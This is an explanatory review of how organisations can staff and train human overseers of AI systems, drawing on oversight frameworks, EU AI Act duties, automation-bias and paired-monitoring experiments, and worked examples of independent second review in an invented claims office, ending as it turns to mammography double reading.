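# Teams or individuals for overseeing AI systems, and how to train the overseers

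## What overseers of AI systems do

Human oversight of AI is the work of watching an AI system in use and stepping in when it errs or becomes dangerous. An overseer may be a radiologist who reads scans alongside a diagnostic program, an air traffic controller who accepts or rejects a flight path that a computer proposes, or a clerk who checks the payments that an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps by itself) wants to make. Some overseers work alone, while others share the work with a colleague or belong to a team in which each member watches something different. Organisations that use AI systems have to choose among these arrangements and train people for them. Much of what researchers know about both the arrangements and the training comes from aviation, nuclear power and industrial plants, where people supervised automatic machinery for decades before present AI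 systems existed.

The interdisciplinary framework *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal rules call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice a mistake doesn't count as an overseer. An organisation has to assign the role to particular people, train them for it and give it a place in its structure.

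### Monitoring, judging risk, intervening

Gaube and colleagues describe the job as a loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk in what it is doing, decides whether to act, and then intervenes or leaves things as they are. The overseer then resumes monitoring, in a situation that the intervention may have changed. For example, a radiologist notices that a program has missed a bleed on a head scan, judges that the mistake endangers the patient, decides to override the program, and rewrites its report.

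On this account, monitoring is signal detection, the task of telling a meaningful sign from background noise. Overseers collect cues, such as a broken rule, a low confidence score or a result that disagrees with an outside benchmark, until they have enough evidence to justify acting. Monitoring can fail because the software hides a cue, delays it or scatters it over several screens. Overseers may also miss a cue in plain view, which is more likely on a badly designed display or after hours of passive watching, which people do poorly. Or they may see the cue but misread it out of habit, inexperience or worry about the consequences of intervening.

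Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, proposed that an overseer needs causal power (a real means of changing what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and the available remedies), self-control (the ability to choose an action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). How much power is enough depends on the system. The overseer of a factory robot that works beside a person may need a stop button. For a program that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report the fault to the developer. Overseers have no power if the stop button does not work or the office routinely ignores their objections. Self-control can fail through no fault of the overseer. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that anyone's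 attention would wander, the fault lies in how the organisation designed the job.

Organisations also differ in how much they expect of overseers. The least demanding aim that Gaube and colleagues list is handover, where a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the overseer to find and override wrong outputs. Synergy requires the person and the system to perform better together than either would alone, and the evidence for that is discouraging. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review for general readers, people have trouble telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as systems improve, and they sometimes introduce errors into correct outputs. The article gives the hypothetical example of a hospital program that gets 90 percent of diagnoses right, while doctors get 80 percent right. Those doctors would probably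 struggle to know which diagnoses to overturn. People also feel more comfortable with an AI system once they hear that a human is involved, even when that human changes nothing, so overseers can increase trust in a system without making it safer.

Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight of systems made of several interacting agents may not be feasible, and that organisations may also need to build limits into such systems before deployment.

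### An invented claims office

At a hypothetical insurance company, AI agents handle claims and send 30 cases an hour to people for checking, or 240 in an eight-hour shift. A person needs 3 minutes to check a case by reading the claim, the policy and the agent's proposed decision. The proposed decision is wrong in 12 of the 240 cases, or 5 percent, and nobody knows beforehand which 12. Checking every case takes 12 hours of work per shift, so one person cannot do it alone. Real offices will have different figures, and many will not know their own error rate, because measuring it requires someone to recheck cases that already looked fine.

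### Three layers of oversight

Checking cases one at a time is only part of the job. Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight, and each has an example from a hospital:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, which the overseer can halt, change or override before they do harm. A radiologist corrects an error in an AI-written report on a specific patient.
- Systemic oversight deals with the system's behaviour over many cases, and its remedies are retraining, redesign or a change in how people use the system. A designer watches for model drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data, and eventually retrains the system.
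- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining.

Oversight needs more than one layer because some faults are invisible in any single case. In the framework's hiring example, a program scores applicants from recorded interviews. Its transcription gets worse with poor sound, and worse again when the applicant's first language is not English. A hiring manager watching one video may notice the bad sound, but only someone who compares scores across groups of applicants can see that the program is marking a whole group down. The framework therefore assigns that comparison to a technician and has compliance officers judge whether a reported pattern amounts to unfair treatment.

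The layers are roles, so one person can hold two of them. They work only if people pass information between them. The hiring manager who distrusts a score can ignore it for that applicant, but the program will keep making the same mistake until she reports it to someone who can fix or stop the program.

### Four ways to staff the job

The simplest arrangement is a single overseer. In the claims office, one clerk would approve or reject cases from the queue alone. One person may also oversee many systems at once. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes a working group on autonomous driving that imagined one remote overseer for a fleet of vehicles. The overseer would wait for a vehicle to request help instead of watching continuously.

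In joint monitoring, two or more people watch the same system at the same time and can talk to each other. For example, two clerks might watch the same display of incoming claims and discuss what looks odd. Conversation can improve their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is going on, what it means and what comes next. It can also lead one clerk to adopt the other's mistake.

In independent second review, a second clerk judges the same claim without seeing the first clerk's verdict, and the office looks into the cases where they disagree. If the second clerk can see the first verdict, the second check may add less than an independent one would.

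In layered oversight, different people check different things. One clerk checks individual claims, an analyst looks each week at whether the agents have begun to refuse more claims of a certain type, and a compliance officer checks that refusals follow the law and the policy terms. An organisation can combine these arrangements. The claims office could let one clerk handle small payments, require an independent second review above a certain sum, and also employ the analyst.

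Gaube and colleagues include a template for documenting oversight, with an entry called "composition of oversight" for recording whether an individual or a team oversees the system. The template does not recommend either, but filling it in can expose a bad arrangement. When Gaube and colleagues filled it in for hiring, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. They noted a similar risk between controllers and their supervisors in air traffic control. This danger is worth looking for, but both findings come from thinking a case through on paper and do not show how often it occurs or how many errors it lets through.

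The seminar report is no more decisive. It doesn't recommend a team over an individual or the reverse, so an organisation has to look elsewhere for evidence on that choice. The seminar, which led to the framework, took place in June and July 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Langer and colleagues mention roles distributed within oversight teams, collaboration between overseers as a human-factors problem, and a control room from which staff could step into conversations between patients and therapy chatbots. The legal working group raised "centralized versus distributed oversight" as an issue.

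### How overseers err, and how to count it

The best-known failing is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking at the other information available. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which the machine's output serves "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In plainer words, the overseer treats the machine's answer as a reason to stop looking. It produces two kinds of error:

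- An omission error is a problem that the overseer misses because the aid did not report it. The software that marks suspicious claims stays silent, and the clerk approves a repair bill that is dated before the accident.
- A commission error is a wrong recommendation that the overseer follows although other information contradicts it. The agent proposes refusal because the policy has lapsed, and the clerk refuses the claim with proof of payment in the file.

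Overseers also make the opposite error, overriding correct decisions because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. Measuring both tendencies takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of real errors that an overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags. If a clerk in the claims office sees all 240 cases and flags 9 of the 12 wrong decisions and 19 of the 228 right ones, her hit rate is 75 percent and her false-alarm rate is about 8 percent.

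The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are each easy to game when used alone. A clerk who flags everything has a perfect hit rate, and one who flags nothing never raises a false alarm. The share of correct verdicts is an even worse measure, because a clerk who approved all 240 cases unread would be right 95 percent of the time. The clerk with the 75 percent hit rate is doing reasonably well, but because errors are rare, 19 of her 28 flags are mistaken, and whoever handles those flags may start to dismiss them without checking.

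### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes parts of this job a legal duty for providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and for deployers, which use the systems in their work.

Article 4 of the AI Act concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI with an understanding of its risks, and applies to systems at every level of risk. It originally obliged providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, that their staff had a sufficient level of literacy. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, softened this duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Both versions appear in a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to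 the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Legislators said they made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms. In practice, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), organisations have to document their training and awareness programmes but do not have to certify anyone's competence.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act set further requirements, but only for high-risk systems, a class that includes many uses in hiring, credit, policing and medicine. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg summarised them for the seminar report by Langer and colleagues. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use, to a degree that matches its risks, autonomy and context, and can intervene, for instance by stopping it or overriding its output. The provider must either build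 the necessary measures into the system or set them out in the instructions for the deployer. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article specifies how much training overseers need or how many overseers there must be, except that two people must separately verify matches from certain biometric identification systems.

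The Omnibus postponed both articles without changing their wording. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but separate rules apply to systems that public authorities use. The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for AI in some regulated products whose own safety law already protects people equally well.

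In insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. It doesn't cover deciding claims on household policies, so the invented claims office would probably have only the Article 4 duty. A health insurer whose claims agents also influence its prices could well fall under all three articles.

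## Two people watching the same system

The law lets the insurance company with the invented claims office choose whether one clerk or two watch the screen. When researchers have compared pairs with single operators, the pairs have mostly done no better, even though large passenger aircraft fly with at least two pilots and "four eyes see more than two" is a common saying in safety work. The reasons suggest when a second watcher would help.

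### Why a pair might do better or worse

The simplest argument for a pair is that each person catches some of what the other misses. If two watchers each miss one error in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error only one time in a hundred. Engineers install duplicate pumps and sensors for the same reason. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, a 2016 conference paper by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, objects that the calculation assumes independent parts, and people who know that someone else is doing the same job are not independent.

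A colleague might also help just by being in the room. Psychologists call this social facilitation. *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's report to NASA on five studies of how people use automated aids, describes a 1920 experiment in which 93 percent of participants came up with more word associations in company than alone. Other experiments found that company made people perform worse, especially at unfamiliar or complex tasks. In 1965 Robert Zajonc reconciled these results by proposing that an audience strengthens whatever a person is already most inclined to do. His theory suggests that a colleague at the next desk would make a clerk who usually reads the file read it more keenly, but would entrench the habit of a clerk who usually just clicks "approve".

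The two main reasons to expect a loss are distraction and social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share responsibility for the same task. Social loafing affects mental as well as physical work. In a 1989 experiment that Skitka describes, people in groups of three thought of 75 percent as many uses for a common object as people working alone. They also made more than twice as many errors when spotting brief flashes on a computer screen, a task much closer to an overseer's.

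Loafing is not necessarily a sign of laziness. Cymek and colleagues rely on an explanation by Steven Karau and Kipling Williams, who argued in 1993 that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to affect an outcome they value. Pairs who check an automatic system are very prone to loafing because one diligent person can usually verify all of its output. Each member can reasonably think that the other's check will be enough, and if both think so, the output goes unchecked.

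A single overseer can already rely on the machine. Skitka tested this with 80 students in a simplified flight simulation. Half had an automated aid that announced events needing a response, and the other half had only the instruments. The aid failed to announce six events that the instruments showed plainly. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to miss more. A second human watcher therefore joins someone who has often already handed part of the job to the machine.

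### Forty-eight pairs and forty-eight solo operators

Skitka and her colleagues ran the most direct test of joint monitoring in the same simulation and later published it in an aviation psychology journal as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). They recruited 144 students and formed 48 two-person crews, with the other 48 students working alone.

The screen showed four things at once. The operator used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched a map and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point, and watched gauges for any that moved into a red zone. An automated aid in the remaining corner announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told everyone that the map and gauges were always right, and that the aid was very good but sometimes failed.

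It failed to announce six events, which gave each crew six chances to make an omission error. It also gave six wrong instructions, for example by reporting that a gauge was in the red when the gauge showed a normal value. Anyone who followed a wrong instruction made a commission error. Participants could have avoided all twelve errors by looking at another part of the same screen.

In the pairs, one student acted as pilot and the other as co-pilot. Both learned all the tasks and were told they were responsible for monitoring. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor while working through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's radio and navigation work.

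The experimenters also varied the training. They told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and a second group that they must. They told a third group that they must check, and also taught them about omission and commission errors, why people make them and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

Participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors on average, out of six possible of each kind. Just over half made at least one omission error, and almost 80 percent followed at least two wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error, and nor did the "Verify" prompt. Only training had an effect, and only on commission errors:

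| Training | Average commission errors (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Told they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told they must verify | 3.31 |
| Taught about the two kinds of error, and told to verify | 2.59 |

A short briefing about the bias helped people resist wrong instructions, which adding a second person did not. But even the best-trained group obeyed more than two wrong instructions in six, and its members missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

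### How much the missing difference proves

A result of "no significant difference" does not show that pairs and single operators are equally good. Scores varied between crews with a standard deviation of about 1.8 errors. By a rough calculation, a study with 48 crews of each kind would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about one error out of a possible six. The study could easily have missed a drop in omission errors from 1.85 to 1.3 with a second person, an improvement many safety managers would pay for.

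If two people each miss an average of 1.85 of six events, or about 31 percent, and their misses are independent, they will both miss the same event about 10 percent of the time, or 0.6 of the six. A drop that large would probably have shown up in the experiment. The second person may therefore have helped, but very likely far less than an independent observer would have.

The design also put the pairs at a disadvantage. The co-pilots had to concentrate on a competing task unrelated to the flight. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to get the pilot to act. The participants were students earning course credit, who lacked a professional's training and fear of crashing. Some of this resembles real work, since most second watchers have other duties, but it means the experiment tested a distracted assistant rather than a second full-time monitor.

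Kathleen Mosier and colleagues ran a companion study with professional pilots in a NASA simulator, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem there too. The study shows that two trained professionals can both be affected by it, but not whether two do better than one, because, as Skitka notes, it had only two-person crews and no comparable group of pilots flying alone. Cymek and colleagues later cited the published version, from 2001, as another failure to find an obvious benefit from teams, though it is weaker evidence for that than the student experiment.

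### Measuring the loafing

Skitka counted errors but did not record who looked at what, so she could not tell whether the pairs loafed or got in each other's way. Cymek and colleagues designed their experiment to tell the difference. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated control room at a chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals by doing sums and exchanged coolant by opening valves in the right sequence. They also monitored an automatic system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another and announced what it would do. To check each of the 144 diagnoses, a participant had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure, and compare them with the system's conclusion.

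Some participants did everything alone. The others did the arithmetic and coolant tasks alone but believed they shared the monitoring with a partner at the next workstation. Movable walls separated the desks, and the rules forbade talking. The experimenters said they would judge only the team's result, so a check by either partner would count for both.

On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked 85. When Cymek and colleagues counted a diagnosis as checked if either partner had checked it, the pairs reached 125, which was not a statistically significant difference from 112. Two people who each checked at the solo rate and skipped diagnoses independently would have covered about 137. On these averages, the pairs got roughly half the gain that a second person could have brought, with twice the labour.

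That half may be real, but with 36 participants there can have been only about nine pairs, too few to settle whether 125 is better than 112. More discouragingly, the pairs' advantage nearly vanished after about the first eight minutes, as the solo operators got used to the work and checked slightly more while the people with partners checked slightly less. An organisation that tried paired monitoring for only ten minutes would have overestimated its benefit.

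In the questionnaires, people with partners knew they were not solely responsible for the monitoring, but they didn't report feeling significantly less motivated or accountable for the result than people working alone, and they rated their own performance about as highly. A supervisor would therefore not detect this kind of loafing just by asking overseers whether they were taking the job seriously.

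The automatic system in this experiment never made a mistake, because Cymek and colleagues wanted participants to come to trust it as people trust very reliable machines. They could therefore measure how often people checked but not how many errors they missed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that include this measure. Participants who worked with a partner and expected only the team's result to matter checked less and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Even when both partners' detections were combined, the pairs did no better than one person.

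Another group in the same experiments also worked with partners but expected feedback afterwards on their own performance. They checked about as often as people working alone and found about as many failures, and as pairs they began to outperform single operators. Each person expected their own work to be visible, but they had no more skill or time than the other pairs, and no better display. This is the most useful finding on pairs for someone who has to set up a monitoring desk.

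Telling people that they are responsible may not have the same effect. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants using an AI-based dashboard that sometimes erred. Some first read that the system could make errors, and others read that the decision was their responsibility. The warning made people check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. Earlier flight simulation studies had found that making people answerable for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, so the evidence on accountability is mixed. One plausible explanation is that people respond much more to the prospect of someone looking at their results than to a written reminder that they are responsible.

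### When the pair can talk

The partners in the chemical-plant experiment could not speak to each other, so they could not ask for help when unsure about a strange case, which many people would consider the main benefit of a pair. But conversation can also lead two people who doubt the machine's output to accept it.

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 326 online workers. They saw a short profile of a criminal defendant and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that courts in several American states have used, and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. After nine practice cases, 93 people judged six defendants alone. The others worked in 92 groups of two or three, discussed each defendant in a chat window and had to agree on an answer. Each correct prediction earned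 40 cents. COMPAS was right about only 57 percent of the defendants in the pool.

Groups made the right prediction in 57.8 percent of cases and individuals in 55.3 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Behind these similar scores, the groups behaved quite differently. They went along with the program in 73 percent of cases, against 60 percent for individuals. Chiang and colleagues reported separately how often people stuck with the program when it was wrong and how often they rejected it when it was right. Those figures convert into the two rates that describe an overseer:

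| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong prediction (hit rate) | 47% | 32% |
| Rejected a correct prediction (false-alarm rate) | 37% | 24% |

Discussion made people less likely to overrule the program, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The two rates fell by similar amounts, so people did not become noticeably better at telling good predictions from bad ones. For a system that is usually right, fewer needless overrides could be a real benefit. But if the second person is there to catch the system's mistakes, the fall in the hit rate from 47 to 32 percent outweighs that benefit.

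The way groups used the program's prediction in their chats may explain this. Many discussions opened with the prediction, which others then had to argue against. Some people cited it to support what they already thought. When members could not agree, some groups used it as a tiebreaker, and one participant asked, "should we go with the machine?" When two overseers discuss a case, the machine's prediction can likewise count as a third vote, one that doesn't change during the discussion.

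Group discussion still had some benefits. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, and in groups that gap shrank to under 2 points, though groups and individuals did not differ reliably on most of the other fairness measures. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they rightly overruled COMPAS, which could matter in an office where overruling it takes some courage. Groups whose members had judged similar defendants differently beforehand relied on COMPAS less than like-minded groups did, but they were no more accurate.

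None of these experiments used a language model or an AI agent. COMPAS, which predates such systems, gives a yes-or-no prediction, and participants could verify the chemical-plant monitor with two clicks. A clerk checking an agent's decision on an insurance claim has to read for three minutes, so the temptation to leave the work to a colleague may be stronger. A fluent written justification might also sway a discussion more than a bare prediction does. Both are guesses based on older systems and would need to be tested.

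### Taking the second person away

Organisations seldom add a second watcher. More often they already have two and want to cut one. Uber's self-driving test cars carried two employees until late 2017, when the company went down to one. In March 2018 one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the lone operator was looking down instead of at the road. Nobody else was in the car to notice that the operator had stopped watching. A colleague might have prevented her death by telling the operator to look up, but one crash can't show how often a colleague would do that, and the student experiments give reason for doubt.

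Aviation regulators have moved more slowly on the same question. Manufacturers asked EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, to consider letting one pilot fly a large airliner alone during the cruise while the other rests. They also had in mind a later stage with one pilot for the whole flight. EASA required any such arrangement to be at least as safe as two pilots at the controls, and commissioned research to find out whether it could be.

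The project's simulator trials show what a lone watcher would face. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes trials in which airline crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. In each run, one pilot left the cockpit as if to rest, and a problem then arose. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill and slowly got worse, so the remaining pilot had to judge when to call the colleague back. In the other, two faults led to the failure of two hydraulic systems, which required a long list of actions.

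The colleague returned about two minutes after the call. The rules then allowed 15 minutes for recovery from sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, during which the returning pilot could not act or take part in decisions. A resting colleague is therefore a poor substitute for one who is watching, because they arrive late and have to catch up on what has happened. The same would hold for an AI overseer whose only backup is a supervisor on call. Rutten and colleagues meant the trials to reveal types of problem, not to measure how often they would occur, and say they had too few participants for statistics.

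EASA concluded that, with present cockpits and within the limits of the research, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise is as safe as two. The aviation trade press report *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (AIN, 2025) said that more research and new technology would be needed first. The agency now wants manufacturers to prove any new cockpit aids in ordinary two-pilot flights before it considers removing a pilot.

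Laboratory studies fail to show that a second watcher helps, yet the aviation regulator EASA refuses to let airlines do without one. This is partly because the experimenters required evidence of a gain, while EASA required evidence that there would be no loss, and the data are too limited to show either.

The main reason is that a second pilot does much more than look for errors. EASA listed five main concerns: detecting that a pilot has become incapacitated, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks, and physiological needs such as going to the toilet. Only cross-checking resembles what the students were doing. The others are about having somebody fit and awake at the controls at all times. A pair can therefore be much safer than one person over a ten-hour flight, even if it is no better at spotting a faulty instrument.

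A second pilot may also matter most when no instruction covers the situation. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper on small electric aircraft, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues look at major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55 percent of them, and in over 45 percent of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. Neogi and colleagues say that a single pilot with advanced automation may gain some advantages but will lack a colleague and the teamwork methods that airlines teach. The pair experiments used fixed rules and known right answers, so they did not test whether two people improvise better than one person with an automated system.

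### When a second watcher is worth having

In the invented claims office, joint monitoring would waste the clerks' time. At 3 minutes a case, a clerk gets through 160 cases in an eight-hour shift. Two clerks studying the same cases together would still cover only 160 of the day's 240, so even if they never missed anything, they would stop only about 8 of the 12 wrong decisions. If they split the queue instead, and each catches three out of four wrong decisions, they stop 9 and have four hours left over between them. Claims can wait, so an office that wants a second opinion on a difficult one can get it later.

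The case for a second watcher is stronger when an AI agent may have to be stopped within seconds, for example before it sends money or changes the settings of a power plant. Someone must then watch without interruption, and one person can't guarantee that for a whole shift, because they may leave the screen, fall asleep or spend ten minutes absorbed in one odd event. The second person is there mainly to keep the watch continuous, as a second pilot is, and any extra errors the pair catches are an added benefit. The two should therefore not take breaks together, and each should be able to see whether the other is still paying attention.

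An organisation that uses pairs to catch errors has to make each person's checking visible. In the 2018 experiments, pairs beat a single operator only when this was done. Software that records which files each overseer opened and which problems each one flagged would let a supervisor give each person feedback on their own checking. Scoring the team as a whole recreates the condition in which people loafed. Giving the two members different duties can also stop each from relying on the other, but it raises questions of authority that need separate treatment.

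The second person also needs time for the job and access to information other than the machine's conclusion. In another of Skitka's studies, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. They were told how reliable each source was, and across 18 variations of the story they mostly followed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in her simulations had obeyed wrong instructions because they never looked at the gauges, not because they looked and trusted the computer more. A second watcher who reads the same alerts on the same screen is therefore likely to miss whatever the alerts omit, while one who has the original documents or raw sensor readings open has a chance of noticing it.

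Active checking also suits people better than sitting and waiting. Neogi and colleagues point out that a much-quoted early report on human and machine abilities called people poor passive monitors, not poor monitors in general. Two people watching a quiet display are both monitoring passively. An organisation that pays for a second person should give that person something to examine, such as a sample of the agent's finished work. Unlike the co-pilots' multiplication problems, the task should be about the system they are supposed to be watching.

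## Two people checking the same output separately

Two people who watch a screen together can each rely on the other to catch errors, or talk each other into accepting the machine's answer. Independent second review is meant to prevent both. Each reviewer judges the output alone, without seeing the other's verdict, and the organisation compares the verdicts afterwards. How much this helps depends mostly on how often both reviewers miss the same errors.

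### What the second reviewer adds

Let q be the share of real errors that one reviewer misses, and suppose the other misses the same share. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss a given error with probability q × q, or q². If they tend to miss the same errors, the probability is higher:

share that both miss = q² + r·q(1 − q)

Here r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. At r = 0 the misses are independent and the pair's miss rate is q². At r = 1 the reviewers miss exactly the same errors, so the pair's miss rate is q and the second reviewer adds nothing. At r = 0.3 the pair's miss rate is three tenths of the way from q² to q. The formula follows from the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no events, which is the probability of both happening minus q², all divided by q(1 − q).

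Suppose each clerk in the invented claims office has a hit rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and ignore for now that one clerk cannot read all 240 cases in a shift. On average, one clerk would catch 8.4 of the 12 wrong decisions and mistakenly flag 11.4 of the 228 correct ones.

Now a second clerk also reads every case, and the office rechecks any case that either clerk flags. Each clerk misses 30 percent of the errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 9 percent, so the pair catches 91 percent, or 10.9 of the 12 errors. If their misses are correlated with r = 0.3, both miss 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 15.3 percent, so the pair catches 84.7 percent, or 10.2 errors. The second clerk catches 70 percent of the errors the first missed in the independent case and 49 percent in the correlated case.

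False alarms also rise, because the office has to re-examine every correct decision that either clerk wrongly flags. If the clerks' false alarms also correlate at 0.3, the number goes from 11.4 to about 19 a shift. The office catches 1.8 more errors but holds up 7.6 more correct decisions, which is a little over four needless re-examinations for each extra error caught. That is worthwhile if one wrong decision costs the company far more than four re-examinations, though the company also has to pay for the considerable staff hours needed to read every case a second time.

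These figures assume that each clerk works as hard as before. In the paired monitoring experiments, people checked less when they had a partner and only the team's result counted. Reviewers who never meet may do the same if they know somebody else will read the file. If each clerk's hit rate falls to 60 percent as a result, the pair catches 76.8 percent at r = 0.3, or 9.2 of the 12 errors, and the gain over one careful clerk shrinks from 1.8 errors to 0.8. If the hit rate falls below about 53 percent, the pair catches fewer errors than one careful clerk working alone.

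### Why careful people miss the same errors

Reviewers who never influence each other can still have correlated misses, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose six of the twelve wrong decisions are easy to catch and each clerk misses 5 percent of them, while the other six are hard and each clerk misses 55 percent. The average miss rate is still 30 percent. Almost none of the easy errors will be missed by both clerks, but about 30 percent of the hard ones will be. Over the whole set, both clerks miss about 15 percent, which is what the formula gives for r = 0.3, so a correlation of that size is not evidence that anyone copied or was careless.

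Other causes come from how an organisation sets up the work. If both clerks use the same screen, and the screen leaves out the photograph of the damaged car, neither can notice that the photograph shows a different car. If the same trainer taught them the same list of warning signs, both will overlook whatever is missing from the list. A clerk who sees that a colleague has already approved the claim has a reason to approve it too.

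The AI system's own answer can be the strongest influence that two reviewers share. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong or when the AI had missed a cancer. Sánchez rates this evidence as weaker than the evidence that AI helps, because it comes from smaller or simulated studies. If the finding holds, a wrong suggestion pushes both reviewers toward the same mistake. Hiding the first clerk's verdict from the second doesn't help with this, because both have read the agent's proposal and its reasons.

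An organisation can reduce the correlation by giving the reviewers different starting points. One clerk could check the agent's proposed decision, while the other reads the claim and the policy, writes down a decision, and only then sees what the agent proposed. Or one could specialise in the policy terms and the other in the documents. If their strengths differ enough, r can fall below zero, and the pair then does better than two independent reviewers would. Working without the agent's proposal is slower, so an office might reserve it for large sums.

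### When the two reviewers disagree

The office also needs a rule for combining the two verdicts. The figures so far are for a rule under which one flag is enough to stop a decision, often described as requiring both clerks to approve. The opposite rule stops a decision only if both clerks flag it. The office could also ask a third person to settle disagreements. The table uses the same invented rates, with r = 0.3 throughout. For the third person, it uses the same assumed hit rate of 70 percent and false-alarm rate of 5 percent on the disputed cases.

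| Rule | Wrong decisions stopped (of 12) | Correct decisions held up (of 228) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8.4 | 11.4 |
| Stop if either flags | 10.2 | 19.0 |
| Stop only if both flag | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Third person settles disagreements | 9.1 | 4.6 |

An office that stops a decision only when both clerks flag it pays for two reviewers but catches fewer errors than one would. This rule makes sense only where stopping a correct decision does serious harm. An office can adopt it by accident, for example if its software approves any decision that only one clerk flags.

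Having a third person settle disagreements looks best in the table. It catches more errors than a single reviewer and raises fewer than half as many false alarms, and the third person would see only about 19 of the 240 cases. But the hit rate assumed for that person is optimistic, because clerks mostly disagree about hard cases. With the six easy and six hard errors from the earlier example, a third clerk of ordinary skill would catch only 53 percent of the disputed errors, and the total caught would fall to 8.5, almost the same as for one reviewer. If the third person did no better than a coin toss on the disputed cases, the arrangement would have exactly the hit rate and false-alarm rate of one clerk. So whoever settles disagreements needs something the first two lacked, such as more experience, more time or access to the original documents.

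When errors are serious and re-examination is easy, an office should stop a decision if either clerk flags it. A third person is more useful when false alarms are the bigger problem, for example when customers wait weeks for a payment held up by mistake.

### Reading mammograms twice

Breast cancer screening has relied on independent second review for decades. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, though several countries have too few radiologists to keep this up. Even with double reading, screening misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports a detection rate of only about 70 to 72 percent in the German programme between 2011 and 2016.

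The same article describes the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) as the first randomised controlled trial of AI in a mammography screening programme. Its final results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, an AI program scored each scan for risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

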